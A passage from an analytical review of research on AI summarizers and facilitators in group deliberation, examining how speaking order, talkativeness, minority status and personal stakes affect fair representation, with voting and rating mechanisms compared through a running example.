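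These methods equalize different things. An instruction to give speakers equal attention leaves the interpretation of "equal attention" to the model. Keeping a separate record for each speaker makes it harder for one person's point to get lost in a long transcript, but the model may still give some records more weight when it combines them. Equal weights give each person the same influence, regardless of their stake. Only the method that compares how much each person says with how much they usually say still uses the amount as evidence of how much they care.

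### Telling the model to attend equally

The simplest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to give all speakers equal attention. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested this instruction on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Five models summarized each debate using four methods, including a plain request for a summary and one that added the instruction. Each method was applied to both the official English translation and the multilingual original, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

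To score a summary, a separate model read it and reconstructed what each speaker had said. BERTScore then measured how similar in meaning each reconstruction was to the original speech. Speakers missing from the summary scored zero. Three human experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

Scoring each speaker separately catches errors that a single score for the whole debate would mostly miss. In an invented debate about office spending, John wants more money for doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste. Swapping their opinions in the summary lowers the overall score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but lowers the average score per speaker from 0.77 to 0.50. The measure is still crude, since a fair paraphrase gets 0.56, barely more than the 0.51 for a summary that leaves out one of the three speakers. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing speakers than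 for judging whether a summary is good.

With the plain request, most models were worst at representing speakers in the middle of a debate. The instruction had no significant effect on this pattern in any of the five models, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the estimates suggested a slightly stronger bias. The instruction also significantly lowered GPT-5's scores. For a speaker halfway through a debate, the regression predicts a score of 0.42 without the instruction and 0.28 with it. GPT-5 may have mentioned more people and said less about each, but the regression can't confirm that.

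*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that telling models to "be fair with your output" made little difference to their summaries of political tweets and product reviews. One of the paper's measures compares the mix of opinions in a summary with the mix in the sources, and lower scores are better. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8 with a plain prompt and 30.7 with the fairness instruction. When the prompt also told it to work out how many of the texts took each side before summarizing, its score improved to 27.5. The same addition worsened the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested, from 28.6 to 31.7.

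Counting may help larger models because it replaces a vague aim with a definite task. In a group chat, though, the prompt would have to specify a count of people, since a count of messages would give Ben four votes for Monday.

### A record for each speaker

The other two methods that Cunningham and colleagues tested divide the work into steps. In one-level summarization, the model reads each speech on its own and fills in a template with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. It then combines these records into a summary of the debate. Two-level summarization adds a step in between. The model uses the records to write one summary of all the positions, one of the issues, one of the arguments and one of the proposals, then writes the final summary from those four.

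The table shows the scores that the published regression coefficients predict for the first speaker, a speaker halfway through, and the last speaker.

| Model | Plain request | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
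| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Two-level summarization made the scores more even in every model. Some of this came from lower scores for early speakers. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09, while the middle speaker's rose by only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 had a better result, because its middle speaker's score rose slightly more than its first speaker's fell.

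One-level summarization did not work for Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the two smallest models. It significantly deepened the dip in the middle, mainly because the last speakers' scores rose so much while the middle speakers' scores hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues write that their hierarchical methods consistently reduce the bias toward early speakers, but these two models already favored late speakers, and one-level summarization made them do so far more. A likely reason is that the model still has to read a long list of records in order, so it can neglect the middle of the list just as it neglected the middle of the debate.

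The paper also contradicts itself about GPT-5, describing it as the only model without a speaking-order bias but saying elsewhere that all the models show a strong one. The coefficients fit neither description well, because they show a modest, statistically significant decline from the first speaker to the last, with no significant dip in the middle.

These results concern when people spoke. The regression has no term for the length of a speech, so it can't show whether separate records help people who say little. But someone who speaks throughout a meeting is more likely to have a turn near the beginning or the end. Removing the speaking-order bias would take that advantage away from Ben, though he might keep others.

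To limit the effect of talk share, the system would also have to gather all of a person's turns into one record and limit the length of each record. Cunningham and colleagues made one record per speech. If Ben takes twenty turns in a meeting and Chloe takes one, a record for each turn would give Ben twenty records and Chloe one. With one short record per person, Ben's four mentions of Monday would take up one line, and so would Chloe's preference for Thursday.

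The record must also keep Chloe's reason. The parliamentary template has no field for what a speaker stands to gain or lose, although the field for arguments could hold it. If the model shortened her remark to "prefers Thursday", it would discard the best evidence of her stake before comparing her with anyone else.

The model's other biases can also affect the records. In the Claude models, summaries represented English speeches more accurately than speeches in other languages, and separate records mostly did not help. Left-of-center parties also got fuller coverage than others. In Phi-4, this political difference was measurable only with the hierarchical methods, because the plain summaries left out so many speakers that there was little to compare.

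### Whether separate contributions protect minority views

A system could avoid part of this problem by having people write their views separately from the start, so that nobody can talk over anyone else. But a model still has to combine what they write, and a Stanford study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), found that models represent unusual opinions less well.

The researchers asked a different group of 300 people in the United States to write an opinion on each of ten questions. The topics included tipping, refugee policy and how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models summarized the opinions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on ratings from 4,500 other people, each of whom had written an opinion and then judged how well a summary reflected it. The trained model scores how well a summary represents each opinion, from 0 to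 1.

The researchers' automatic method for finding minority opinions converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for texts far from their neighbors. Across the ten questions, these unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the result. The average gap was similar in all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040.

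The gap is consistent but small. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used. The trained model's scores also had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgments. That was much better than the best general-purpose model's correlation of about 0.20, but it leaves plenty of room for error on individual opinions.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes also scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Fewer than 10% of the people in either the self-described minority or the automatically identified one were in both. One person who felt in the minority wrote about using AI to talk about post-traumatic stress. The automatic method didn't pick out that opinion, but it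 picked out one from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

Neither method measures how much each person has at stake. The first person may well have had more to lose than the second, but a system that protected only unusual opinions would protect the opinion about kombucha. Either method can easily identify Chloe because only she wants Thursday. If Ana also had a child to collect and wanted Thursday, the two of them would be the majority, with no less at stake.

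The researchers suggest that people who feel in the minority write less confidently or clearly, which makes their opinions easier to overlook. They illustrate this with examples but don't test it by changing the wording. If they are right, having people write separately would reduce the effect of how much each person talks, but not the effect of how assertively each person writes.

Speaking order seems to matter less here than in the parliamentary debates. In lists of up to 1,000 opinions, the researchers found no consistent effect of position for GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B, although their introduction mentions order bias as a finding. This may be because the model read separate texts instead of following a conversation, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

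The lower scores also may not be a fault. If a short summary of 300 opinions reflects how common each view is, it will leave out some rare ones. This argument is weaker for a meeting of three, where the summary has room for everyone's views.

### Giving each person equal total weight

Equal weighting goes further than separate records because it fixes how much each person counts in the result. A system could do this with a transcript in four steps:

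1. Match every remark to a speaker.
2. Add up each speaker's support for each option.
3. Divide by that speaker's total, so that everyone's support adds up to 1.
4. Add the results across speakers.

Ben's four mentions of Monday then count for a quarter each. If he had mentioned Monday three times and Thursday once, he would contribute 0.75 to Monday and 0.25 to Thursday. A colleague who states no preference has a total of zero, so the system can't do the division and must either ask that person or leave them out. A silent colleague may still have a preference. In the mock juries, some jurors may never have said aloud what they had written in private.

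The Habermas Machine, an early Google DeepMind system, avoids these calculations by collecting a statement from each person and holding a simulated election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each person privately writes 10 to 200 words about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts from each person's text how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings, giving each person's ranking equal weight, and returns the winners. The participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the top one. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

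Each person gets one ballot, however long their opinion is. A longer opinion could still influence the drafts, or help the model predict its writer's ranking more accurately. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, warns that the model may misread people who struggle to express their views, so the result could favor more articulate people even though every ballot has the same weight.

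Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues placed the texts on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the position in question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after criticism. The second round let people object when a statement gave their views too little weight, and the revised statements were also more popular than the first ones.

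These weights compare minorities with majorities. They don't show whether someone who wrote 200 words had more influence than someone who wrote 10, or whether the people with the most at stake got what they needed.

The system deliberately uses rankings. According to the later essay, adding up strengths of preference questionably assumes that one person's strength can be compared directly with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings don't show that Ben's preference is mild and Chloe's is strong. Suppose the colleagues add Tuesday as a compromise. Ben and Ana rank the days Monday, Tuesday, Thursday, and Chloe ranks them in the opposite order. Monday still beats each of the other days by two votes to one, even if Ben and Ana would hardly notice a move to Tuesday.

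*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Working with people separately has a drawback here, since Ben might give up Monday if he heard Chloe explain her problem. But in the experiments, groups whose members were simply shown each other's opinions became no more united, while agreement in groups that used the machine rose by about eight percentage points on average.

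### Ratings without a rule

The Habermas Machine combines rankings with a fixed rule. Later studies have given models everyone's ratings without specifying how to combine them, so how much each person talks can't affect the result. These studies test whether a model given everyone's preferences treats people predictably.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small open-weight models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four people. Each person had rated 25, 50 or 75 unnamed items from 0 to 100, and the models had to recommend ten. The researchers scored how closely these lists matched those that standard rules would produce, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

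Three of the models mostly produced lists closest to those made by adding up everyone's ratings. With 25 items, Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 against that rule. Gemma 3 came closer to a rule that picks the items with the highest rating from any one person (0.95). Random lists scored about 0.67 because each list contained ten of the 25 items. Different rules also often recommend the same items. A high score therefore means that a model's list resembles a rule's list, but it doesn't prove that the model used that rule.

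The models' explanations were also unreliable. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it. As the lists grew longer, some models' explanations more often cited diversity or similarity, which the models had not been asked to consider.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested newer models on choices where adding up the ratings and the least misery rule, which goes by each option's lowest rating, favor different options. In one case, two people rated five options like this:

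| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the ratings favors C, which the second person loves and the first dislikes, while least misery favors D. When Du told the models to choose a reasonable way to combine these ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D.

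Du used 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't say who should choose the rule, the models recommended an option without asking in 93% to 98% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest sum 96% of the time with invented ratings and 56% with film ratings. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 44% and 27%. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

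All three models applied both rules perfectly in 1,500 trials where Du named the rule, so ability wasn't the problem. An instruction to treat everyone equally doesn't specify which rule to use, and the choice can decide the outcome. Thursday wins if the model adds up the colleagues' stakes. If it first rescales everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10, the difference in stakes disappears and Monday wins by 20 to 10.

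Du's cases involved two people with complete numerical ratings, which is much simpler than a meeting. But if models apply different rules even when they are given everyone's exact preferences, separating the speakers in a transcript won't make the final decision predictable.

### Comparing people with their usual talk

Equal weighting and short records of equal length both discard how much each person said. This removes the advantage of being talkative, but it also removes any evidence of how much each person has at stake. A system that has seen the same people in earlier meetings could keep some of this evidence by subtracting how much each person usually talks from how much they talked this time, and treating the difference as a sign of stake.

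In the earlier model, talk is the sum of stake, habit and chance, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. An observer who knows a person's habit exactly can estimate their stake by subtracting the habit from their talk and halving the remainder, since stake and chance contribute equally to its variance. The mean squared error is then 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the best estimate from talk alone and 1 for ignoring talk.

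In practice the observer has to estimate the habit. Suppose a person's stake and chance vary independently from one meeting to the next. The average of *n* earlier meetings then equals the habit plus noise with a variance of 2/*n*. Combining that average with what is known about people in general leaves a variance of 2/(*n* + 1) in the habit, and the error in the estimated stake becomes

1 − (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 4)

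| Earlier meetings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.55 |
| Habit known exactly | 0.50 |

Four earlier meetings would provide two thirds of the possible improvement, so a team that meets weekly could have a useful record in about a month.

This correction assumes that stakes change independently between meetings, but some people always have more at stake, such as a payroll manager in meetings about payroll. If she talks more every week because she cares more, the system will treat the extra talk as habit and subtract it. Suppose half the variance in stakes comes from such lasting differences. Even with a perfect record of everyone's usual talk, an estimate based only on how much each person's talk differs from usual would have an error of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for uncorrected talk.

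The method would also miss Chloe's need for Thursday. If she does her usual 10% of the talking and Ben does his usual 60%, the amount they talk is no evidence that either has more at stake than usual. The correction removes Ben's undeserved advantage, but only Chloe's remark about her son shows that she needs Thursday. And if she talks less than usual because she has to leave early to collect him, the correction will lower its estimate of her stake because of the same obligation that makes her stake high.

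### Equal weight as a rule of fairness

Chloe also loses under equal weighting, by two votes to one. Defenders of equal weighting can reply that this isn't a mistake, because the weights represent how much power each person should have, not how much Chloe has at stake. On Niko Kolodny's view, for example, Chloe's need for Thursday wouldn't entitle her to a bigger vote.

Equal ballots are also easier to check. Anyone can verify a count of two to one, but few people could verify a model's claim that Chloe's stake is 9. Equal ballots also give people less reason to make speeches for the notetaker, since Ben's vote counts the same however often he repeats "Monday". And a model that estimates stakes badly could do more harm than one that doesn't estimate them at all, especially if it mistakes confidence for need.

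The reply works when the group has agreed to decide by vote, but not when the system's job is to report how much people care. Using equal weights as an estimate of that implies that Ben, Ana and Chloe all have the same stake, which is false. If people who care more tend to talk more, equal weights would also underestimate how much talkative people care, on average, as would any estimate that ignores talk.

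A system can count votes equally and still report how much each person has at stake. It could say that Monday leads by two votes to one and that Chloe has to collect her son on Mondays, then leave the decision to the group. Ben and Ana could keep Monday or decide that their slight preference isn't worth the trouble it causes Chloe. Current models seem able to present a choice this way if told to. When Du's prompts said that the users should decide how to trade off their preferences, all three models explained which option each approach would favor and asked which approach to use in at least 99.9% of the conflicts.

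## Correcting by asking people how much they care

To tell the group about Chloe's stake, a system could estimate it from her one remark about her son, or it could ask her. Her answer wouldn't depend on how much she said in the meeting, how firmly she said it or what her job is. But people can answer dishonestly, and they may use the same rating scale differently.

### Private ratings

The simplest method is to ask each person to rate privately, from 0 to 10, how much the choice of day matters to them. If all three colleagues tell the truth, Ben answers 2, Ana 1 and Chloe 9, and Thursday wins by 9 to 3.

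Ben could change this result by exaggerating. If he reports 10 instead of 2, Monday wins 11 to 9. Any answer above 8 would be enough, and he faces no penalty for lying. Chloe can't prevent this by exaggerating too, because the scale stops at 10 and Monday would still win 11 to 10. If all three answered 10, Monday would win 20 to 10, the same two-to-one result as an ordinary vote.

Ratings can do worse than a vote when only some people exaggerate. If Chloe's real stake were 2 but she reported 10, she could outweigh the honest total of 3 for Monday, even though Monday would have more supporters and they would together have more at stake. If the people who exaggerate also dominate meetings, ratings would bring back the bias the company wanted to remove.

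Asking for a reason makes lying a little harder. Chloe can point to a fixed commitment, while Ben would have to invent one and remember it next time. But it also favors people who are good at giving reasons, an advantage they lose when everyone gives only a number.

Honest answers can still mislead if Chloe and Ben mean different things by a 9. Labels on the scale help. A 0 could mean "I wouldn't notice", a 5 "I'd have to rearrange something every week" and a 10 "I couldn't attend". With these labels, the scale measures what would happen to a person rather than how strongly they feel, so it fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of a stake better than a bare number does.

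### Collecting answers before the discussion

Facilitators can use the nominal group technique to hear from everyone before anyone can dominate. People first write down their ideas in silence, then take turns reading out one idea at a time while the facilitator records each one without debate. The group discusses the list to clarify it, and finally everyone privately ranks or scores the ideas. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) mentions the technique as one way for a facilitator to add structure to a discussion.

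With this procedure, Chloe would write down Thursday and her reason before Ben spoke, and she would get as much time to read as he would. A model could easily run the procedure, since it would start by just sending three private messages and waiting. But the usual final step gives everyone the same number of ranks or points, so Monday would still win by two to one. The group would also have to record how much each person has at stake.

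Answers collected before a discussion can become outdated, because what people learn in it can change how much they care. The system could ask again afterwards, but a changed answer wouldn't show whether a good argument or social pressure caused the change.

### A fixed budget of points

If people have to spread a limited number of points over several decisions, exaggerating how much they care about one leaves them fewer points for the others. Suppose the three colleagues must also choose between two options each for holiday cover, new software and a seating plan. Their stakes are as follows.

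| | Meeting day | Holiday cover | Software | Seating plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Chloe | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each person gets 18 points. If every point has the same small chance of changing a result, Ben can compare ways of dividing his points by multiplying the points on each decision by his stake in it and adding up the products. Dividing them in line with his stakes gives

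(2 × 2) + (4 × 4) + (4 × 4) + (8 × 8) = 100

If he moves his eight points from the seating plan to the meeting day, the total falls to 52. He can still exaggerate how much he cares about Monday, but only by giving up influence over something he cares about more.

But Ben does better by putting all 18 points on the seating plan, which gives 144, than by dividing them honestly. An ordinary budget rewards people for concentrating their points on whatever matters most to them, so Ben would appear not to care about the other three decisions at all.

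### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting removes this incentive by requiring more credits for each extra vote on the same decision. The total is the square of the number of votes, so three votes use 9 credits and ten use 100. The third vote adds 5 credits to the total, and the tenth adds 19.

A person gets the most from their credits when the last vote on every decision brings the same benefit per credit. The benefit of a vote is proportional to the stake, and its price rises roughly in proportion to the number of votes already bought. The best number of votes is therefore proportional to the stake. With 100 credits, it is

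votes on a decision = stake × 10 / √(sum of the person's squared stakes)

Ben's squared stakes are 4, 16, 16 and 64, which add up to 100. He therefore does best by casting 2, 4, 4 and 8 votes, the same numbers as his stakes. Ana's and Chloe's squared stakes each add up to 100 too, so their best votes also equal their stakes, and Thursday wins by 9 to 3. Ben could buy ten votes for Monday and win by 11 to 9, but he would have nothing left for the other decisions. His total on the earlier measure would then be 20 instead of 100. Even putting everything on the seating plan would give him only 80.

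The assumption that every vote has the same chance of changing the result is doubtful in a group of three. If Ben can guess that Chloe will cast nine votes against him and Ana one vote with him, he knows eight of his own would only tie and a ninth would win. He might also move credits from the seating plan to the meeting day because he expects to win on the seating plan anyway. His votes would then reflect what he expects to happen as well as how much he cares.

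A budget also doesn't make one person's points comparable with another's. The example worked because everyone's squared stakes had the same sum. Suppose instead that Ben still has a stake of 2 in the meeting day but doesn't care about the other decisions, while Chloe has a stake of 9 in all four. Ben spends all his credits on ten votes for Monday. Chloe has to spread hers, so she casts five votes on each decision (4 × 25 = 100). With Ana's one vote, Monday wins by 11 to 5. Nobody exaggerated, but Chloe was outvoted even though she had the most at stake, because caring about every decision left her fewer credits for each.

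The budget shows which decisions Ben cares about most, but not whether he cares about them more than Chloe does, because everyone gets the same total. A company could charge real money for the credits, which would provide a common unit and match Azrieli's use of willingness to pay. But a highly paid manager could then buy Monday more easily than a new employee could.

### The burden of answering

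A rating takes a few seconds, while quadratic voting requires people to learn a pricing rule and consider several decisions at once. The extra effort may be worthwhile for an annual budget, but it is hardly worthwhile for a group chat about one meeting.

A model can reduce the burden by asking only when the answer could matter. If all three colleagues wanted Monday, their stakes couldn't change the result. When the vote is two to one, the model needs to find out only whether Chloe has more at stake than Ben and Ana together.

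People mind unnecessary questions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the charity-allocation study, asked participants what they disliked about a facilitator that summarized the discussion. The most common request, from 71 of them, was for fewer interruptions, and one complained about being asked to repeat and clarify what they had already said. Yet 52 participants wanted more or better-aimed questions from a different facilitator that probed their reasoning.

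### Privacy and reluctance to contradict a superior

Ratings are hard to keep private in a small group. If the system announces that Thursday won by 9 to 3, everyone knows that Chloe answered 9, because nobody else wanted Thursday. Ben can subtract his own 2 from Monday's total and learn that Ana answered 1. The system could announce only the chosen day, but then nobody could check the sum. Giving reasons reveals even more. Chloe may not mind mentioning her son, but a colleague who needed Thursday for medical treatment might not want to say so.

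If Ben is Chloe's manager, she may not want to contradict him even in a private message. She might doubt that the message will stay private, or expect Ben to guess who objected. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to hide who raised an objection. They formed 24 groups of four and, in each group, randomly gave three members senior roles and one a junior role. The junior could privately send a dissenting view to a model, which reworded it and posted it to the group as its own. The model also wrote counterarguments itself, so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

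The channel increased the juniors' participation but lowered their satisfaction and their psychological safety, the sense that they could speak up without suffering for it. When the model only posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. One possible reason is that a junior who uses the channel may have to watch the seniors dismiss an argument without being able to defend it openly.

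That problem might not affect ratings, because a rating counts toward the total even if it persuades no one. But the juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment had no real boss to fear, so the reluctance could be greater at work. The experiment measured psychological safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, but not how much the decision mattered to the junior, so it can't show whether the extra participation came from people with a lot at stake.

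### Asking quiet people to speak

A facilitator can also ask people who have said little a follow-up question, such as "Chloe, would Monday cause you any problems?" This needs no scale or budget, and it could bring out a reason that nobody thought to include on a form. Several experiments have tested models that prompt quiet members this way, but none asked specifically about stakes.

In a study first posted as a preprint in 2025, Alsobay and colleagues tested 281 groups of five on a hidden-profile task, in which each member has only some of the facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them. The groups chose a fictional city to host a sporting event. Some had no facilitator, some saw one message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator.

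As a facilitator, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, and 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. In 61% of its groups, all five members contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. The least active member contributed more facts on average, while the most active contributed about as many as before. It seems possible to get quiet people to contribute more without making talkative people contribute less.

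The groups did not make better decisions, however. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator, and the differences among the four conditions were not significant. Members had shared the facts, but many groups still chose the city that had looked best to each member at the start. Asking Chloe could fail in a similar way if her colleagues heard her reason and still picked Monday.

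*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports better results from another hidden-profile task, in which 138 groups of three chose a job candidate. GPT-5 wrote to the whole group in one condition and to each member privately in another. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue against an emerging consensus. In both conditions, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate unanimously, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

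The experiment tested all three kinds of message together, so encouraging quiet members may not explain this gain. The number of words each person wrote was similarly unequal in every condition. Part of the improvement could also come from facilitated groups agreeing more often, since a group with two correct votes and one wrong one counted as a failure.

The comparison between public and private messages is more relevant to how to ask. Groups that received public messages shared an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups that received private messages and 1.7 for groups without a facilitator. Only the difference between public messages and no facilitator was significant. Private messages had no clear advantage in this study, where participants had nothing embarrassing to reveal and no manager to contradict.

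Neither hidden-profile study measured stakes. Alsobay and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee and used an imaginary event. In the hiring task, all three members earned a bonus if they unanimously chose the right candidate, so they had the same reason to want the right answer.

### Turns, inclusion and stakes in the charity study

The charity-allocation study comes closer to a disagreement about preferences. It involved 879 people in two experiments. In the larger one, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions, one without a facilitator and one facilitated by each of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarized what people had said, and the other intervened when it detected a problem, such as low engagement or agreement without reasons.

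| Facilitator | Human turns per discussion | Variance in turns within a group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 2.22 |
| Summarizing | 14.0 | 2.39 |
| Problem-spotting | 14.0 | 2.14 |

The standard errors of the variances are about 0.2, so the table shows no clear change in inequality. The smaller experiment compared three models and had no unfacilitated condition. In it, the variance was 1.75 with Gemini and 2.51 with Claude 4.5 Haiku, but people also took fewer turns with Gemini (10.3, compared with 12.4 with Claude). If everyone had cut their turns by the same proportion, the variance would have fallen from 2.51 to about 1.73. The lower variance therefore doesn't show that Gemini made participation more equal.

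Even so, many participants who preferred a facilitator gave inclusivity as the reason. They may be right, because someone can feel included when a model acknowledges their one remark, even if they don't speak again. But feeling included is poor evidence that a system has learned what people need.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring stakes. Before each discussion, participants privately divided a budget among three charities. The division shows how strongly each person favored one charity over another, but everyone's shares add up to the same total, so it has the same limitation as a budget of points. A survey also asked people how invested they were in the outcome, and those who were more invested were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). That analysis doesn't show whether the groups gave more weight to the people who cared most.

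In the experiment, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without a facilitator. The researchers suggest that facilitators can steer a group by repeating proposed splits, which makes an unusual proposal more prominent. A model that collects ratings could have a similar effect if it mentioned Ben's 10 before Chloe had answered, so it should collect every rating before showing any.

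### An agent that has to discover preferences

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask enough questions. An agent plans a trip for two to six people, each played by another model with a hidden table of preferences about things like transport, food and attractions. The table labels most preferences by strength, as "must", "prefer", "avoid" or "reject". The 650 tasks contain nearly 63,000 preferences, or about 23 per person, but each person reveals only one to three in an opening message. After that, each person says little unless the agent addresses them or a plan conflicts with a strong preference.

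The agent keeps a table of what it thinks each person wants. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly recorded 64% of the preferences, and none of the other eight recorded more than 31%. GPT-5.1 recorded 31%, although a model acting as judge rated its interaction with the travelers almost as highly as DeepSeek's, so an agent can interact well with people and still fail to find out most of what they want.

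A test of stakes needs hidden tables of this kind, but the simulated travelers are easier to read than real people. Cheng and colleagues told them to state a "must" firmly and a "prefer" mildly, so an agent that assumes firm wording means a strong preference will usually be right. Among real colleagues, the same agent would give too much weight to blunt speakers. The travelers also have little reason to exaggerate or to hide an objection from a superior, and they are unlikely to tire of questions.

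The scoring assumes that strengths are comparable across people. A satisfied "must" always earns 2 points and a satisfied "prefer" earns 1. Fairness is the lowest person's total divided by the highest person's, so a plan can score poorly even when it satisfies everyone fully. Suppose one traveler has three "musts", another has one, and neither has any other preferences. A plan that satisfies all four gives totals of 6 and 2, for a fairness score of only 33 out of 100.

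### A facilitator that questions short replies

GUIDE, the facilitator that Liu and colleagues tested in live conversations, follows 53 written rules that models derived from earlier discussions and the participants' comments on them. Liu and colleagues told the model that studied those discussions to look for differences in effort. If one person writes long, reasoned paragraphs and another replies "ok", the facilitator should ask the second person for specific reasons. The finished rules include similar advice about members who are "coasting".

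This is a useful response to Chloe's silence, but it rests on a guess about why people say little. Chloe may write "ok" because she is on her way to collect her son, not because she is leaving the work to others. Asking why she agrees also may not reveal what problems Monday would cause her. Other GUIDE rules would suit her better, such as those under which the facilitator invites silent people to comment on the details of a proposal and steps in when one member claims to speak for another.

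Liu and colleagues compared 154 groups that used GUIDE with 144 earlier groups whose facilitators had handwritten instructions for each task. The GUIDE groups reported less friction (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale) and slightly more comfort in speaking, but whether people felt heard did not differ significantly. The researchers didn't assign groups to the two facilitators at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of these results.

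They didn't report any measure of how much each person cared about the outcome. In the negotiation task, the experimenters set the possible payments and showed them to everyone, so the facilitator had nothing to discover. In the open discussion, participants could earn $2 by sending at least six messages of more than five words, so some may have talked for the money.

GUIDE's handling of concessions could also hide how much someone cares. Liu and colleagues told the model that studied the discussions to treat a remark like "I can do B if everyone wants that" as a sign that agreement is near. The facilitator should then thank the person and settle the matter. Under the finished rules, the facilitator is more cautious about concessions early in a discussion and asks for the person's original reasons. Later in the discussion, the rules favor closing quickly once everyone agrees, though one still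 allows a brief chance to explain. If Chloe gives way on Monday, whether anyone asks how that will affect her may depend on how early she does it.
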